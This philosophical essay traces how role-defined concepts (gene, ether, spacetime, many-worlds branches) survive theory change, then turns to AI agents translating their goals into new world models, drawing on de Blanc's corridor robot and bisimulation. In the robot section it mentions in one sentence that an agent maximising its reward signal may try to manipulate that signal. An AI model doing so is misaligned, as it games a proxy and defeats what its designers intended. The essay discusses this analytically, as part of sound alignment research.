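In the 1950s Seymour Benzer tested this with a virus that infects bacteria. He collected mutants that could not grow in one strain of bacteria, called the restrictive strain. To measure recombination, he infected a strain in which the mutants could grow with two of them at once, then transferred the offspring to the restrictive strain. Only a virus that had combined the undamaged parts of both parents could grow there, so Benzer could detect a single recombinant among millions of viruses. To find the unit of function, he infected the restrictive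 strain directly with two mutants at once. If they grew, each supplied what the other lacked, so their defects lay in different units; otherwise, both had a defect in the same unit.

His results led him to define three units:

- A *recon* is the smallest unit that recombination can exchange. He estimated it at no more than about two pairs of bases.
- A *muton* is the smallest unit that can change to produce a mutation. He put this at no more than about five pairs.
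- A *cistron* is a unit of function, and is typically hundreds of pairs long or more.

Benzer showed that the name "gene" had covered several roles, and that nothing in the chromosome is the smallest unit of recombination, mutation and function. The classical description, written as a Ramsey sentence, is therefore false. Lewis's qualification "or near enough" can hardly apply when the units differ in size by a factor of a hundred. The earlier change from protein to DNA had not made the description false.

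Biologists kept the word "gene" and mostly used it for the unit of function. Of Benzer's terms, only "cistron" became widely used. But the unit of function was hard to define too. In the 1970s researchers found that the cells of animals and plants cut segments out of the RNA copy of a gene before using it to make protein. The cells can join the remaining segments in different ways, so one stretch of DNA can yield several proteins.

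### A gene for prediction and a gene for development

In *What Genes Can't Do* (2003), the philosopher Lenny Moss distinguished two concepts of the gene that biologists still use. People identify a *gene-P* by its effect on a trait and use it to predict that trait. A "gene for blue eyes" is a gene-P. It need not have any particular sequence, since many different changes to the DNA can prevent an eye from making brown pigment. A *gene-D* is a developmental resource, a particular stretch of DNA that cells use as a template, often in many tissues and for many products. It is not "for" any one trait. Moss warned against combining the two concepts, as people do when they imagine that a stretch of DNA contains instructions for blue eyes.

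Biologists had to reconsider the molecular definition after the Human Genome Project found only about 23,000 protein-coding genes in humans. The ENCODE consortium, which began in 2003 to catalogue every functional element in the human genome, found that cells transcribe most of the genome, that transcripts often overlap, and that some products come from widely separated pieces of DNA. In 2007 Mark Gerstein and colleagues proposed that a gene is a union of DNA sequences that together encode a coherent set of possibly overlapping functional products. The sequences need not be adjacent, and the products may be RNA instead of protein.

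This definition leaves out regions that only regulate other genes. The operator, Kitcher's example, therefore doesn't count as a gene, although a breeder who traced a trait to a mutation in such a region could still treat it as a gene-P. So the word "gene" has changed less than the set of things it refers to. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) begins with a historian's list of sixteen things that biologists had taken the gene to be, including an undefined unit, a spherical unit and a segment of nucleic acid. The philosopher Marcel Weber describes the term's reference as "floating". Baetu (2010) thinks that classical and molecular geneticists pick out the same DNA more often than Weber and Waters admit.

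### Did facts or purposes divide the gene?

Benzer's results suggest that new facts split the concept of the gene. Breeders wanted to predict traits and Muller wanted to understand the gene's chemistry, yet they shared one concept for decades because nobody could show that its criteria picked out different things until Benzer did. The ENCODE findings also suggest that new facts split the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ingo Brigandt holds that molecular geneticists still use the concept for much the same purpose as before, to explain how DNA contributes to RNA and protein, although what they call a gene now varies with the research context.

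Facts alone don't settle what to count as a gene. A plant breeder and an embryologist can accept the same DNA sequence and experimental results and still count genes differently. Weber found that fruit-fly researchers often move from one concept of the gene to the other within a project. They first find a stretch of DNA through its effect on a trait, then isolate it and study what its products do throughout the embryo. They change concepts because they have moved on to another question.

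Suppose that every trait had its own stretch of DNA, which made one product for use in one part of the body. Breeders and embryologists would still have different purposes, but they would count the same genes and wouldn't need Moss's distinction. So different purposes divide a concept only if the facts allow it. The facts alone aren't always enough, since biologists found little use for the names "muton" and "recon" even though both were real discoveries. Most likely, the facts determined where the concept could split, and research purposes determined which splits lasted. Weber similarly holds that evolution produces such varied genetic material that there are several legitimate ways to classify it, and that researchers choose among them according to their methods and interests.

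### Scientific concepts with a purpose

De Benedetto (2024), in *Theoretical concepts as goal-derived concepts*, argues that "gene", "force" and "hardness" are like the category "things to eat on a diet", where a purpose helps to decide what belongs. He draws on Lawrence Barsalou's psychological research on these goal-derived categories. In materials science, for example, a car tyre, a pane of glass and a diamond can all be typical hard things. They share few properties, but each does well in the hardness test that suits its material. De Benedetto thinks the goal behind "gene", to have a unit of heredity that causes traits, has stayed fixed while biologists' descriptions of genes have changed.

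His evidence is weaker than his conclusion. He applies findings about everyday categories to case studies from the history of science. He cites Brigandt to show that the goal behind the gene concept stayed the same, but Brigandt describes a gradual shift from predicting inheritance to explaining how genes make their products. Nor does the variety of things that count as genes prove that the concept is goal-derived, since jade also covers two different minerals. And whether a change in DNA turns a fly's eyes white doesn't depend on anyone's plans, as whether skis belong among the things to take on holiday does.

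De Benedetto accepts that his account doesn't cover every theoretical concept. He thinks that "energy", "acid", "temperature" and "neutrino" look like ordinary concepts, and that philosophers have to examine each case separately. The line between ordinary concepts and those his account covers is hard to draw, because he also mentions temperature among the terms that other philosophers say are unified by a stable goal.

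A more modest version of his claim seems right. A fly's DNA determines which stretch affects its eyes, but researchers decide whether to define a gene by such an effect. That makes a scientific concept vulnerable to goal reframing, much as "footwear under $100" is. A breeder may have good reason to call a regulatory stretch of DNA a gene, because a mutation there changes her plants. If she starts studying how cells make proteins, she may stop calling it one, although her plants and her knowledge of their DNA are unchanged.

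## The ether and spacetime: role definitions in fundamental physics

Biologists kept talking about genes after learning that they were made of DNA and not protein, but physicists stopped talking about the ether after learning that light doesn't need one, even though the electromagnetic field played much of the same role. Some philosophers have argued that the word "ether" had referred to the field all along. If they are right, a concept defined by its role will survive most changes in theory, so the fact that it survives may not be significant.

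### What the ether did

Nineteenth-century physicists established that light behaves as a wave. Sound is a wave in air and a ripple is a wave in water, so they supposed that light was also a wave in a medium, one that filled all of space. They used this medium, the optical ether, to explain reflection, refraction, interference and polarisation. Augustin Fresnel's version of the theory implied that the shadow of a circular disc has a bright spot at its centre, where waves from all round the edge arrive in step, and experimenters later found the spot. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, reports that James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether better confirmed than any other theoretical entity in natural philosophy.

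In Maxwell's own theory, light is an electromagnetic wave, and the ether carries both light and the electric and magnetic effects between bodies that do not touch. Nobody could say convincingly what the ether was like. Polarised light behaves like a sideways vibration, which a solid can carry and an ordinary fluid cannot, but a solid filling space would be expected to slow the planets, and they do not slow down. Joseph Larmor proposed a fluid that resists rotation. According to The Victorian Web, he meant this only as a working representation, and held that differential equations could express everything knowable about the ether. Heinrich Hertz, who detected electromagnetic waves in 1888, also advised physicists to treat Maxwell's equations as primary and to change their models when necessary.

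Physicists also expected the ether to have a state of rest. If the Earth moves through it, light should take slightly different times to travel along the direction of motion and across it. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for this difference in 1887 and found nothing near the size they expected. Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether by supposing that objects shrink as they move through it, but this made its state of rest impossible to detect. In 1905 Albert Einstein derived the same predictions without an ether, from the principles that the laws of physics are the same for everyone in uniform motion and that the speed of light doesn't depend on its source. Most physicists came to regard the ether as superfluous and kept Maxwell's equations as laws of a field that needs no medium.

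### Did "ether" refer to the electromagnetic field?

Laudan used this history against scientific realism, the view that the success of a well-tested theory is good reason to believe in the things it describes. Putnam had argued that without realism the success of science would be a miracle. By his generous standard, a word refers if something approximately fits what the theory says about it, so Mendel's "gene" and Bohr's "electron" refer despite the mistakes in their theories. But Putnam gave "ether" and "phlogiston" as examples of words that refer to nothing, and Laudan pointed out that ether theories had been far more successful in their day than atomic theories, whose central term did refer. He also listed a dozen successful theories whose central terms, by present standards, refer to nothing. Success therefore seems to be poor evidence that a theory's entities exist.

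Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg gave two replies in *In defense of convergent realism* (1982). One was that a theory can be approximately true even if its central terms refer to nothing. For example, they claimed that nothing in the world is like the gene as Mendel understood it, although his laws were close to the truth. The other was that a word in an old theory refers to whatever we now think plays many of the same causal and explanatory roles. The electromagnetic field explains much of what the ether explained, so "'ether' referred to the electromagnetic field all along".

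Hardin and Rosenberg allowed a word to refer even when nothing fits the theory's description of it. This is looser than Lewis's method for defining terms by their roles, in which whatever fills the role must do what the theory claims, or near enough.

In *Realism without the Real* (1984), Laudan objected that almost any theory would refer by Hardin and Rosenberg's standard. Aristotle thought that heavy bodies fall because they move towards their natural place, Descartes thought that whirling matter drives them down, and Newton explained their fall by gravitational attraction. All three were talking about the cause of fall, but it would be absurd to conclude that Aristotle and Descartes were referring to gravitational attraction, since their ideas ruled out a force that acts at a distance. Laudan accused Hardin and Rosenberg of confusing a shared explanatory agenda with a shared ontology,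 since two theories can try to solve the same problems and still disagree completely about what exists.

Laudan's objection is convincing against a role that lists only the facts to be explained, but a role can also include how the explanation works. The ether and the field both carry waves at a finite speed, and Maxwell's equations describe the waves in both. Descartes's vortices have much less in common with Newtonian gravity, because nothing in them corresponds to Newton's law that attraction weakens with the square of the distance. By this stricter standard, "ether" has a better claim to refer to the field than "vortex" has to refer to gravity. A 1975 review of William Berkson's *Fields of Force* describes the change from ether to field as a reinterpretation, after which people called the medium a "field".

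Other realists have avoided the question of reference. Vickers (2013) describes a prominent strategy of identifying the parts of a false theory that produced its success and claiming approximate truth only for those. For example, Fresnel's formulas for how much light a pane of glass reflects also follow from Maxwell's theory, but his ideas about the substance of the ether do not. A realist can keep the formulas and admit that there is no ether.

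### The engineer and the astronomer

Whether "ether" referred to the electromagnetic field matters less to someone with a goal than to Laudan. Suppose that in 1900 a wireless engineer wants to send signals through the ether, and an astronomer wants to measure the Earth's speed through it. The engineer can accept relativity and keep her goal, her equipment and most of her theory, because she needed only something that carries waves. The astronomer has to give up his goal, because the electromagnetic field has no state of rest against which to measure the Earth's speed. Both outcomes are the same whether "ether" referred to the field all along or, as Laudan holds, the ether never existed.

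The two of them use the same word but depend on different parts of the role. A description such as "whatever explains the behaviour of light" is so loose that something in any successful physics will fit it. If the astronomer's assistant reads "ether" as "field" and starts measuring the field's strength, he may think he is continuing the project when he has started a different one. To prevent this, the description of the role has to include whatever the goal depends on, even though this makes it more likely that nothing will fit. If nothing fits, the astronomer has no project left, and he should want to find that out.

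### Spacetime without spacetime underneath

Philosophers proposed a role definition for the ether long after physicists had lost interest in it, but they are trying to write one for spacetime before physicists have a complete theory of quantum gravity. Such a theory would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity, in which gravity is the curvature of spacetime. Physicists have long sought one, and several of the candidates contain no spacetime at the basic level.

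Causal set theory is one of these. Its basic entities are events with no features of their own, some of which causally precede others, with only finitely many events between any two. Its basic description doesn't include durations or distances. Space at a single moment would have to be a set of events none of which precedes another, but such events stand in no relation to one another, so they have neither distances nor neighbours. The theory's developers took encouragement from David Malament's 1977 theorem that, in any reasonably well-behaved spacetime of general relativity, the causal order of events determines everything about the geometry except its scale. They hope to recover the scale by counting events.

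A theory like this seems to undermine its own evidence, a problem philosophers call *empirical incoherence*. Lam and Wüthrich (2018), in *Spacetime is as spacetime does*, explain that experimental results always seem to consist of some object, such as a pointer on a dial, being at a certain place and time. If nothing is anywhere, it is hard to see what could support the theory. A similar problem arises for practical goals, since nearly all of them concern some place and time.

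The philosopher Eleanor Knox proposed that spacetime is whatever fixes the *inertial frames*. An inertial frame assigns positions and times so that a body moves at constant velocity when no force acts on it. A ball on the floor of a smoothly moving train stays where it is. When the train brakes, the ball rolls forward although nothing has pushed it, so the braking train does not provide an inertial frame. Knox also required that the laws of physics take the same simple form in all inertial frames, and that all bodies and laws agree on which frames these are. In general relativity, the metric field, which gives distances and durations, fixes these frames, so on her account it is spacetime.

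Knox (2023), in *Spacetime Structuralism or Spacetime Functionalism?*, argued that the metric field is spatiotemporal because of its role in the theory, not its intrinsic properties. She wrote this draft in 2014 and left it unpublished because her views changed, though she had also defended the inertial-frame account in print. Her definition doesn't require spacetime to be fundamental, so causal sets could underlie the metric field without making spacetime an illusion.

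Lam and Wüthrich thought that this left the hardest part unexplained, namely how something that fixes inertial frames could arise from things that are not in space or time. They proposed two steps:

1. Define the relevant features of spacetime, such as location, by their roles.
2. Explain how the basic entities of the new theory, acting together, fill those roles.

Lam and Wüthrich claimed that physicists need to recover only the features of spacetime that help produce evidence. If causal sets can do everything that a pointer's location does, then the pointer has a location, and experimenters can still read it. They thought no further problem would remain, but admitted that without a complete theory of quantum gravity they could only sketch the second step.

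### Which role is the spacetime role?

In *On Spacetime Functionalism*, Baker (2019) agrees that spacetime is whatever plays the right role but denies that Knox has identified that role. He argues that her definition is circular. Physicists can formulate electromagnetism with two geometrical structures, ordinary four-dimensional spacetime and a larger space that also represents the state of the field. Knox's test gives the usual answer if coordinates on the four-dimensional structure count as frames, but a different answer if coordinates on the larger space do. To decide which coordinates count, one must already know which structure is spacetime.

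He also gives counterexamples. In one imaginary universe, particles teleport instead of moving steadily, and at every instant each is equally likely to be anywhere in a finite space. Inertial frames make no sense there, yet the particles clearly jump about in a space. A less fanciful example is topological quantum field theories, which physicists use as simplified models in quantum gravity research. The measurable quantities in these theories depend only on the overall connectedness of spacetime, so there is no local motion by which to identify inertial frames.

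Baker concludes that spacetime is a *cluster concept*, one that things can satisfy in different ways. Having four legs helps an animal count as a cat, but a cat that loses a leg is still a cat. Similarly, fixing inertial frames helps a structure count as spacetime. Baker reports that Knox was sympathetic to this idea and had meant her criteria to cover mainly Newtonian and relativistic theories.

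James Read and Tushar Menon raised another problem for Knox's account. Part of its appeal is that the structure that fixes inertial frames seems to be the one that rods and clocks measure, but in some cases the two differ. *Two Dogmas of Dynamicism* (2020) mentions their arguments and goes further, denying that anyone can say once and for all what the spacetime role is. According to the paper, the idea of such a role made no sense before special relativity, and general relativity changed it dramatically. If this is right, the role depends partly on the theories of the time, although it was supposed to stay the same when those theories were replaced.

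*Is spacetime curved?* (2025) makes the same point with an existing rival to general relativity. Teleparallel gravity gives the same predictions but attributes gravity to torsion, a kind of twisting, instead of curvature. Knox's criterion favours the curved structure even in this theory. The paper questions why a conception of inertial frames that suits general relativity should apply to teleparallel gravity, since Knox herself wrote that no single concept of an inertial frame is common to all spacetime theories. A supposedly neutral role definition may therefore favour the theory that inspired it.

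There are good reasons to want either a stricter or a looser definition. *Geometrodynamics as Functionalism about Time* (2020) recommends that a concept's role should pick out exactly one thing, which would exclude the easy successes that Laudan complained of. A looser definition, based on a cluster, can cover unfamiliar theories, but it is harder to say when nothing satisfies it. *Beyond the Metric* (2026) takes a middle course, starting from what observers must be able to measure. It requires a deeper theory to recover inertial structure, causal order, metric relations and the effects of curvature as quantities that physical systems can measure and record in comparable ways. This list is more demanding than Knox's, but there is at least a reason for each item. However, it would exclude Baker's teleporting particles, because they cannot form instruments or observers.

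The right list depends on a person's goal. A health service that wants an ambulance within ten kilometres of every village needs distances, and if it wants the ambulance to arrive within fifteen minutes, it also needs durations. It doesn't need a general definition of spacetime. Knox's definition wouldn't serve every goal either. She treats the overall scale of the universe as unphysical because relative distances don't depend on it. Baker notes that the total volume of a finite universe varies with this scale, so a cosmologist interested in that volume needs more than the role Knox describes.

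### Holograms and zombies

Even a complete list of roles might leave something out. Lam and Wüthrich discuss an objection that the philosopher Alyssa Ney first raised about quantum mechanics. A hologram shares many features of an object but doesn't constitute it, and causal sets might likewise imitate things in space without any such things existing. Lam and Wüthrich reply that a hologram doesn't fill the object's role, because it doesn't interact with other things as the object does. A hologram of a cup, for example, can't hold coffee. Their reply works only if the role includes everything the cup does, not just how it looks.

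They also imagine a world that matches ours except that it lacks some intrinsic quality of being spatial. They doubt that this "spacetime zombie" is possible, and ask what the missing quality could be if order, distance and duration are present. People who think functional accounts of pain leave something out can point to how pain feels, but Knox observed that people who believe in a spatial container have only a metaphor to point to. Spacetime therefore seems better suited than pain to a definition by role.

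*Relational Observables, Quiddities, and Structural Realism* (2025) adds an argument from physics. If quantum gravity contains no spacetime at the basic level, it probably makes no sense to suppose that some basic property is spatiotemporal by nature. Physicists have not yet confirmed such a theory, so the argument strengthens the case against the missing quality only for people who expect one to succeed.

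### A tiger is any pattern that behaves as a tiger

The philosopher David Wallace relies on role definitions to defend the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Quantum theory describes the world with a wave function. If the decay of an unstable atom would trigger a device that poisons a cat, the wave function soon contains one part describing a live cat and another describing a dead one. On the many-worlds interpretation, which began with Hugh Everett in 1957, both parts are real. Critics objected that the theory's axioms contain no reference to worlds or cats, and demanded a precise rule for dividing the wave function into worlds.

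Wallace (2002), in *Everett and Structure*, answered that no theory of physics mentions tigers in its axioms either. To predict how a tiger hunts by following its particles, a zoologist would have to solve about 10³⁵ equations at once, and the solution would hardly explain why the tiger ate the deer. She does better to describe the hunt in terms of tigers, deer and camouflage. Wallace concluded that "a tiger is any pattern which behaves as a tiger". He used the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion that a pattern is real if theories that include it explain and predict well. By this criterion, there are two cats after the measurement, because we have to describe a cat in each part of the wave function to predict what happens there.

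Wallace thought the demand for a precise rule was mistaken, because patterns can have imprecise boundaries. A tiger that loses a hair, for example, is still the same tiger. Similarly, physicists describe vibrations in a crystal as particles called phonons, which they can create, detect and sometimes time in flight. This description stops being useful if phonons decay too quickly, but there is no exact rate of decay at which they cease to exist.

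The most serious objection is that Wallace's reason for ignoring small differences is circular. He relies on *decoherence*, in which a large object's interaction with its surroundings makes the interference between parts of the wave function tiny but does not remove it. Physicists normally ignore terms this small because a term's size gives its probability. But in a theory where every outcome happens, probability needs an explanation, and Wallace explains it by how a rational agent would bet before the world branches. That explanation assumes that agents and branches already exist. *One world versus many* (2009), which credits the worry about circularity to the physicist Wojciech Zurek, concludes that Wallace shows at most that the theory yields the usual rule for probabilities if one assumes that rule at the start.

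Quantum theory has a mathematical measure of how far apart two states are. Wallace argues that a pattern is robust if it persists when the underlying state changes slightly by this measure, regardless of how the measure relates to probability. *Decoherence and Probability* (2024) quotes this answer but does not find it sufficient. *Incoherent?* (2025) concedes that the argument would be circular if betting were the only reason to ignore small terms, but maintains that one can establish the branches without probabilities.

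The argument then depends on whether closeness by this measure is a good reason to treat two states as nearly the same. Zoologists can check that a missing hair makes no difference to how a tiger hunts, but nobody can check the wave function as a whole in this way. A role can therefore have vague edges, but the standard for ignoring small differences must not presuppose what the role is meant to define. Wallace (2024) has since qualified his general approach too, holding in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond* that real patterns only partly explain how the objects that physicists describe at different scales are related.

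If Wallace is right about the cats, the concept of a cat has survived a drastic revision of physics, and zoologists can use it as before. But the cat's owner wanted it to be alive this evening, and it will be alive in one branch and dead in another. Wallace regards whether all the later cats are the same cat as a matter of terminology. To know whether she has got what she wanted, the owner needs to know whether one living cat is enough and, if not, how much each branch should count. She can't settle this by working out which patterns are cats.

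## A robot in a corridor: carrying a goal into a new world model

The cat's owner had to work out what an old wish meant under a new physical theory. De Blanc wanted an artificial agent to calculate what its goal meant under a new model of the world. He considered defining the goal by the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about the world. The agent could then maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. But people who build a machine usually want it to change something outside itself, and a reward signal is only a proxy for that change. An agent that maximises only the signal may also try to manipulate it. De Blanc therefore defined the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world and looked for a way to translate it whenever the model changed.

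### Matching two models

His method applies to models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, and the probability of each new state depends on the action and the old state. The agent gets a sensor reading that depends on the state, but doesn't observe the state directly. A *utility function*, U, gives each state a number, which is higher for states the agent prefers.

Suppose that U covers the states of an old model, and the agent now trusts a new model with different states. The translation takes four steps:

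1. For each new state, estimate how probable it is that it corresponds to each old state. Call this table of probabilities φ.
2. Make a second table, ψ, that leads from the old states to the new ones.
3. Adjust φ and ψ until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible.
4. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it corresponds to, weighted by the probabilities in φ.

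In step 3, the agent can predict the effect of an action in the new model directly. It can also translate the new state into the old model with φ, predict the effect there, and translate the result back with ψ. The two predictions should agree. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict the same sensor readings. De Blanc measured disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as one becomes a worse approximation of the other. Let T₀ and T₁ be the old and new tables of transitions for an action, and A₀ and A₁ the tables of sensor readings. The agent then looks for the φ and ψ that minimise

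D(T₁ ‖ ψT₀φ) + D(T₀ ‖ φT₁ψ), summed over all actions, plus D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ).

The formula in his paper has an extra factor in each sensor term, which doesn't fit the dimensions of the tables, so this version follows his description in words.

His example is a robot in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it stays where it is if it tries to go past an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares.

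De Blanc's program started from random tables and improved them in small steps. The best of ten runs matched the left end with the left end, the right end with the right end, the second new square with the second old one, and the fourth new square with the third old one. It matched the middle new square with the second and third old squares, with a probability of about one half each. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, which he had thought most plausible beforehand.

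This was an easy test, because the robot's sensors identify the right end in both models. The only square that was hard to match did not matter to the robot's goal. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large ontologies. His program also got stuck in several solutions that small changes could not improve. The method assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, and he left open how to extend it to continuous models or to models with time steps of different lengths.

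### A translation that the robot would not want

A further objection to the last step is that the translated utility function may not match the robot's goal, even though it "type-checks". Programmers use this term for a function that accepts the right sort of input and returns the right sort of output, which here are new states and numbers.

Suppose a robot thinks it lives on a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is its position number. It then learns that the line really has 100 positions, 0 to 99, and that each old position was a block of ten new ones. The obvious map assigns positions 90 to 99 to the old position 9. All ten therefore have a utility of 9, and a robot that wanted to reach the end of the line has no reason to go beyond position 90. Utility now increases only once every ten positions, though it would have been more natural for it to increase with each one.

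De Blanc's map uses probabilities, so it can reduce such jumps, but it doesn't always remove them. If the four squares of his corridor had been worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, his map would have made the five new squares worth 0, 1, about 1.5, 2 and 3. The first and last steps to the right would each have gained the robot about twice as much as either of the two middle steps.

One remedy is to take all the utility functions whose average over each block equals the old value and choose the one that best satisfies some further preferences, which might be for smoothness, symmetry or simplicity. But the robot's designer has to supply these preferences, and it isn't obvious that smoothness is right. If the goal is to get as far as possible from a fire at position 0, a slope is better. If the last tenth of the line is in the shade and the goal is to keep cool, the staircase is right. If the robot needs a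 charging socket at position 99, both are wrong, because position 98 has no socket. These purposes are indistinguishable in the old model, so no map based on it can determine which utility function is right.

### Grouping states by what they do

De Blanc's criterion also matches states without considering the agent's goal. Suppose a sealed box contains either a diamond or a piece of glass, and nothing the agent does will reveal which. The two states have the same transitions and sensor readings, so a map that swaps them gets the same score as one that doesn't. But if the agent wants to own diamonds, the swap would make it prefer the glass.

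An agent can avoid this by including worth in the comparison. A state's role then consists of what it is worth and what it leads to. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the study of machines that learn from rewards, already group states in this way and call the relation *bisimulation*. According to *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two states belong to the same group if, for every action:

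- the action brings the same immediate reward in both states;
- the action has the same total probability of leading into each group from both states.

The second condition doesn't require the two states to lead to the same individual states, only to the same groups.

This definition lets us derive when a grouping will survive a change in physics. Let r(G, a) be the reward for action a in group G, and P(H | G, a) the probability that a leads from G to group H. Suppose new physics splits each old state into many microstates. If, for each microstate m in G, action a brings reward r(G, a) and the probabilities of moving from m to the microstates in H add up to P(H | G, a), then m is worth exactly as much as G was.

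To prove this, let Vₙ(G) be the most that an agent starting in G can expect to earn in n steps, where it counts each step's reward at a fraction γ of the step before. With one more step to go,

Vₙ₊₁(G) = the maximum over actions a of [ r(G, a) + γ × the sum over groups H of P(H | G, a) × Vₙ(H) ].

With no steps left, every group and every microstate is worth 0. Now suppose each microstate is worth the same as its group when n steps are left. All the microstates in H are then worth Vₙ(H), so an agent in m needs to know only its total chance of entering H, which is P(H | G, a). Its calculation for n + 1 steps is therefore the same as the group's. Repeating this argument covers any number of steps, and the best actions are the same too. The proof works however many microstates there are and whatever they consist of.

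For example, suppose a full cupboard gives an agent 2 units of energy a day and has a 0.5 chance of being full the next day. An empty cupboard stays empty and gives nothing. If γ is 0.9, a full cupboard is worth 2 / (1 − 0.45), or about 3.6. Physicists then discover two kinds of full cupboard. The first kind has a 0.4 chance of staying as it is and a 0.1 chance of becoming the second kind. The second has a 0.3 chance of staying as it is and a 0.2 chance of becoming the first. Both kinds give 2 units a day and have a 0.5 chance of being full the next day, so both are still worth about 3.6.

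The result depends on the assumption that the microstates behave alike. A new physics has to fit the agent's past experience, but that experience may include only averages. If half of all full cupboards give 4 units and the other half give nothing, the average is still 2. An agent that can now tell the two halves apart should stop treating them as one group, even though its goal has not changed. New physics can therefore divide a functional kind by revealing that some of its members never filled the role well.

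Exact equality is also rare. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* reports that bisimulation merged no states in three small simulated tasks: crossing rooms, driving a taxi and fetching a key to open a door. A looser method that tolerates some error let the agent perform optimally with only 13 to 32 per cent as many effective combinations of state and action. The paper also proves that if grouping distorts the agent's one-step estimates by at most Δ, and the agent solves the simplified problem exactly, its long-run values are wrong by at most Δ / (1 − γ). If γ is 0.9, this is ten times Δ. Small differences between microstates therefore do limited harm, but the limit is higher for an agent that plans further ahead, which has a larger γ.

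A related definition groups pairs of states and actions, so that different actions in different states can have the same role. This partly answers de Blanc's question about replaced motors. An agent that used to push a door and now sends it a radio signal can treat both actions as opening the door if they have the same reward and the same probability of leading into each group.

### When the reward changes

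The proof assumed that rewards stay the same. Now suppose that the physics stays the same and the goal changes. An agent is choosing between two items of food, A and B, each of which gives 2 units of energy. It wants energy, so it puts them in one group. It then adopts the goal of energy minus sugar. A contains no sugar and B contains 5 units, so their values are now:

- A: 2 − 0 = 2
- B: 2 − 5 = −3

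If the agent can see only the group, it can't tell the items apart and has to pick at random. Its expected value is (2 − 3) / 2 = −0.5, which is 2.5 less than the 2 it would get by choosing A. If it can also eat nothing, for a value of 0, it should refuse both items, but it still gets 2 less than it would from A. Better planning can't help, because the grouping discarded the one fact that the new goal depends on.

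A grouping suits a new reward if all members of each group have the same new reward and the world's transitions between groups are unchanged. Even a large change of goal, such as a reversal, can meet this condition. If the agent decides to avoid energy altogether, A and B are both worth −2 and still belong together, although the agent should now reject what it used to seek. Adding a second concern, such as sugar, is more likely to break up the group.

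Lehnert, Littman and Frank (2020) studied this problem in simulations in *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning*. In one task, an agent on a three-by-three grid earned a reward by entering the right-hand column. Because moving right was always the best choice, the agent could treat all nine squares as one group and act perfectly. Grouping the squares by column instead let the agent predict when it would be rewarded. When the researchers moved the reward to a different column and moved a barrier, the column grouping still worked, but the single group became useless because the agent needed to know whether to go left or right.

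They then tested every possible grouping of nine states on several sets of tasks. The groupings that best predicted rewards in one task generally yielded more reward in the others than the groupings that had yielded the most in the first. In another experiment, an agent met twenty tasks built from two hidden groupings. It needed only those two when it chose groupings by how well they predicted rewards, but at least four or five to do equally well when it chose them by how much reward they yielded.

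But Lehnert and colleagues point out that a column grouping would not help in a world arranged in rows. Even by predicting energy perfectly, the agent would not have learned about sugar. An agent can protect itself fully by keeping every distinction it knows, but then it hasn't simplified anything. A less demanding precaution is to use groups for everyday decisions and keep the detailed record, so that it can regroup later. Kaj Sotala has proposed that agents should redraw their concepts according to reward, which requires such a record.

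### Knowing what counts

In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu (2016) argued that multiple realizability makes an agent's task harder, although it has so far looked like an advantage because a group can contain any number of different microstates. If many different new states can realize an old category, the agent has no simple bridge law for identifying which of them count.

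Pärnpuu's examples are pain and eye colour. Two people who burn themselves may have different patterns of brain activity, and we would want an agent to recognise that both are in pain. It could look at their behaviour, but that is an unreliable guide to mental states. Eye colour is easier to observe, yet an agent that knows of only one genetic cause of blue eyes may not realise that there are others, in which case it wouldn't know it had a problem to solve. Pärnpuu rated multiple realizability as harder than cases with bridge laws, but easier than cases in which the concepts of two theories have no logical connection, as the philosopher Paul Feyerabend claimed of Newton's and Einstein's theories.

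However, a translation doesn't have to match categories one to one; De Blanc's map can connect many new states to one old state. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a similar map, called a *linear ontology translation*, for models that describe things by numerical features. It recovers the old features by adding up multiples of the new ones. Suppose an agent used to record only the total energy in a meal, and now records the energy from fat, protein and carbohydrate separately. Adding the three recovers the old number, so the old goal still applies. If the new model recorded only a meal's weight and colour, no linear translation could recover its energy.

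Pärnpuu's cases are therefore difficult because the agent has to find the map, not because the map is many-to-one. The proof about microstates assumes the map, so it shows what a microstate is worth once we know its group, but not how to find that group.

A role definition suggests a test, which is to put the object in the role and see what happens. The agent can find out whether something is food by feeding it to someone. But this may kill the person if the object is a poisonous mushroom, and testing whether a match will light uses up the match. For pain, the agent can't observe the result directly. If the agent still believes in the chemistry, a definition by material can be easier to apply, because a laboratory can check a sample's composition safely.

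Recognition also depends on the agent's instruments and skill. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of Neptune, which most astronomers could only infer until Johann Galle saw it through his telescope. The paper adds that two agents with the same observations may differ in how well they infer what they can't see. So two agents that share a definition of pain could still disagree about whether an octopus is in pain.

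Conversely, the goal can be unclear even when the robot can identify every square. In another of Pärnpuu's examples, the corridor becomes a grid of four rows, and the top row is one square longer than the rest. The robot is in the second row and can move only left and right. It isn't clear whether the end of its own row still counts as the right end or whether the goal should have been the extra square above. Better sensors would not help, because "the right end" was precise enough only for a corridor.

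### People may never translate at all

People learn new physics without losing track of their goals. A simple explanation is that they never translate their values into the new physics. They keep using the everyday ontology, in which people and objects are basic, and consult physics only for particular problems, such as calculating the path of a rocket. People might instead define what they value by its role, but that explanation is more complicated.

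A robot collects spare change around the house. Its model of the world contains coins, furniture and people, and its utility function takes these as inputs. A prankster replaces the model with one based on particle physics. The utility function no longer receives coins as input, so the robot crashes. A physics student who has learned the same theory still picks up a coin when she sees one, because she has kept her old model alongside the new one. She never has to decide which movements of particles make up a coin or, harder still, pain.

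On this view, even a believer who loses her faith has only a mild crisis. Her world model contained God, herself, other people and lifeless matter, and it has lost only God, which is a small change compared with replacing people with particles.

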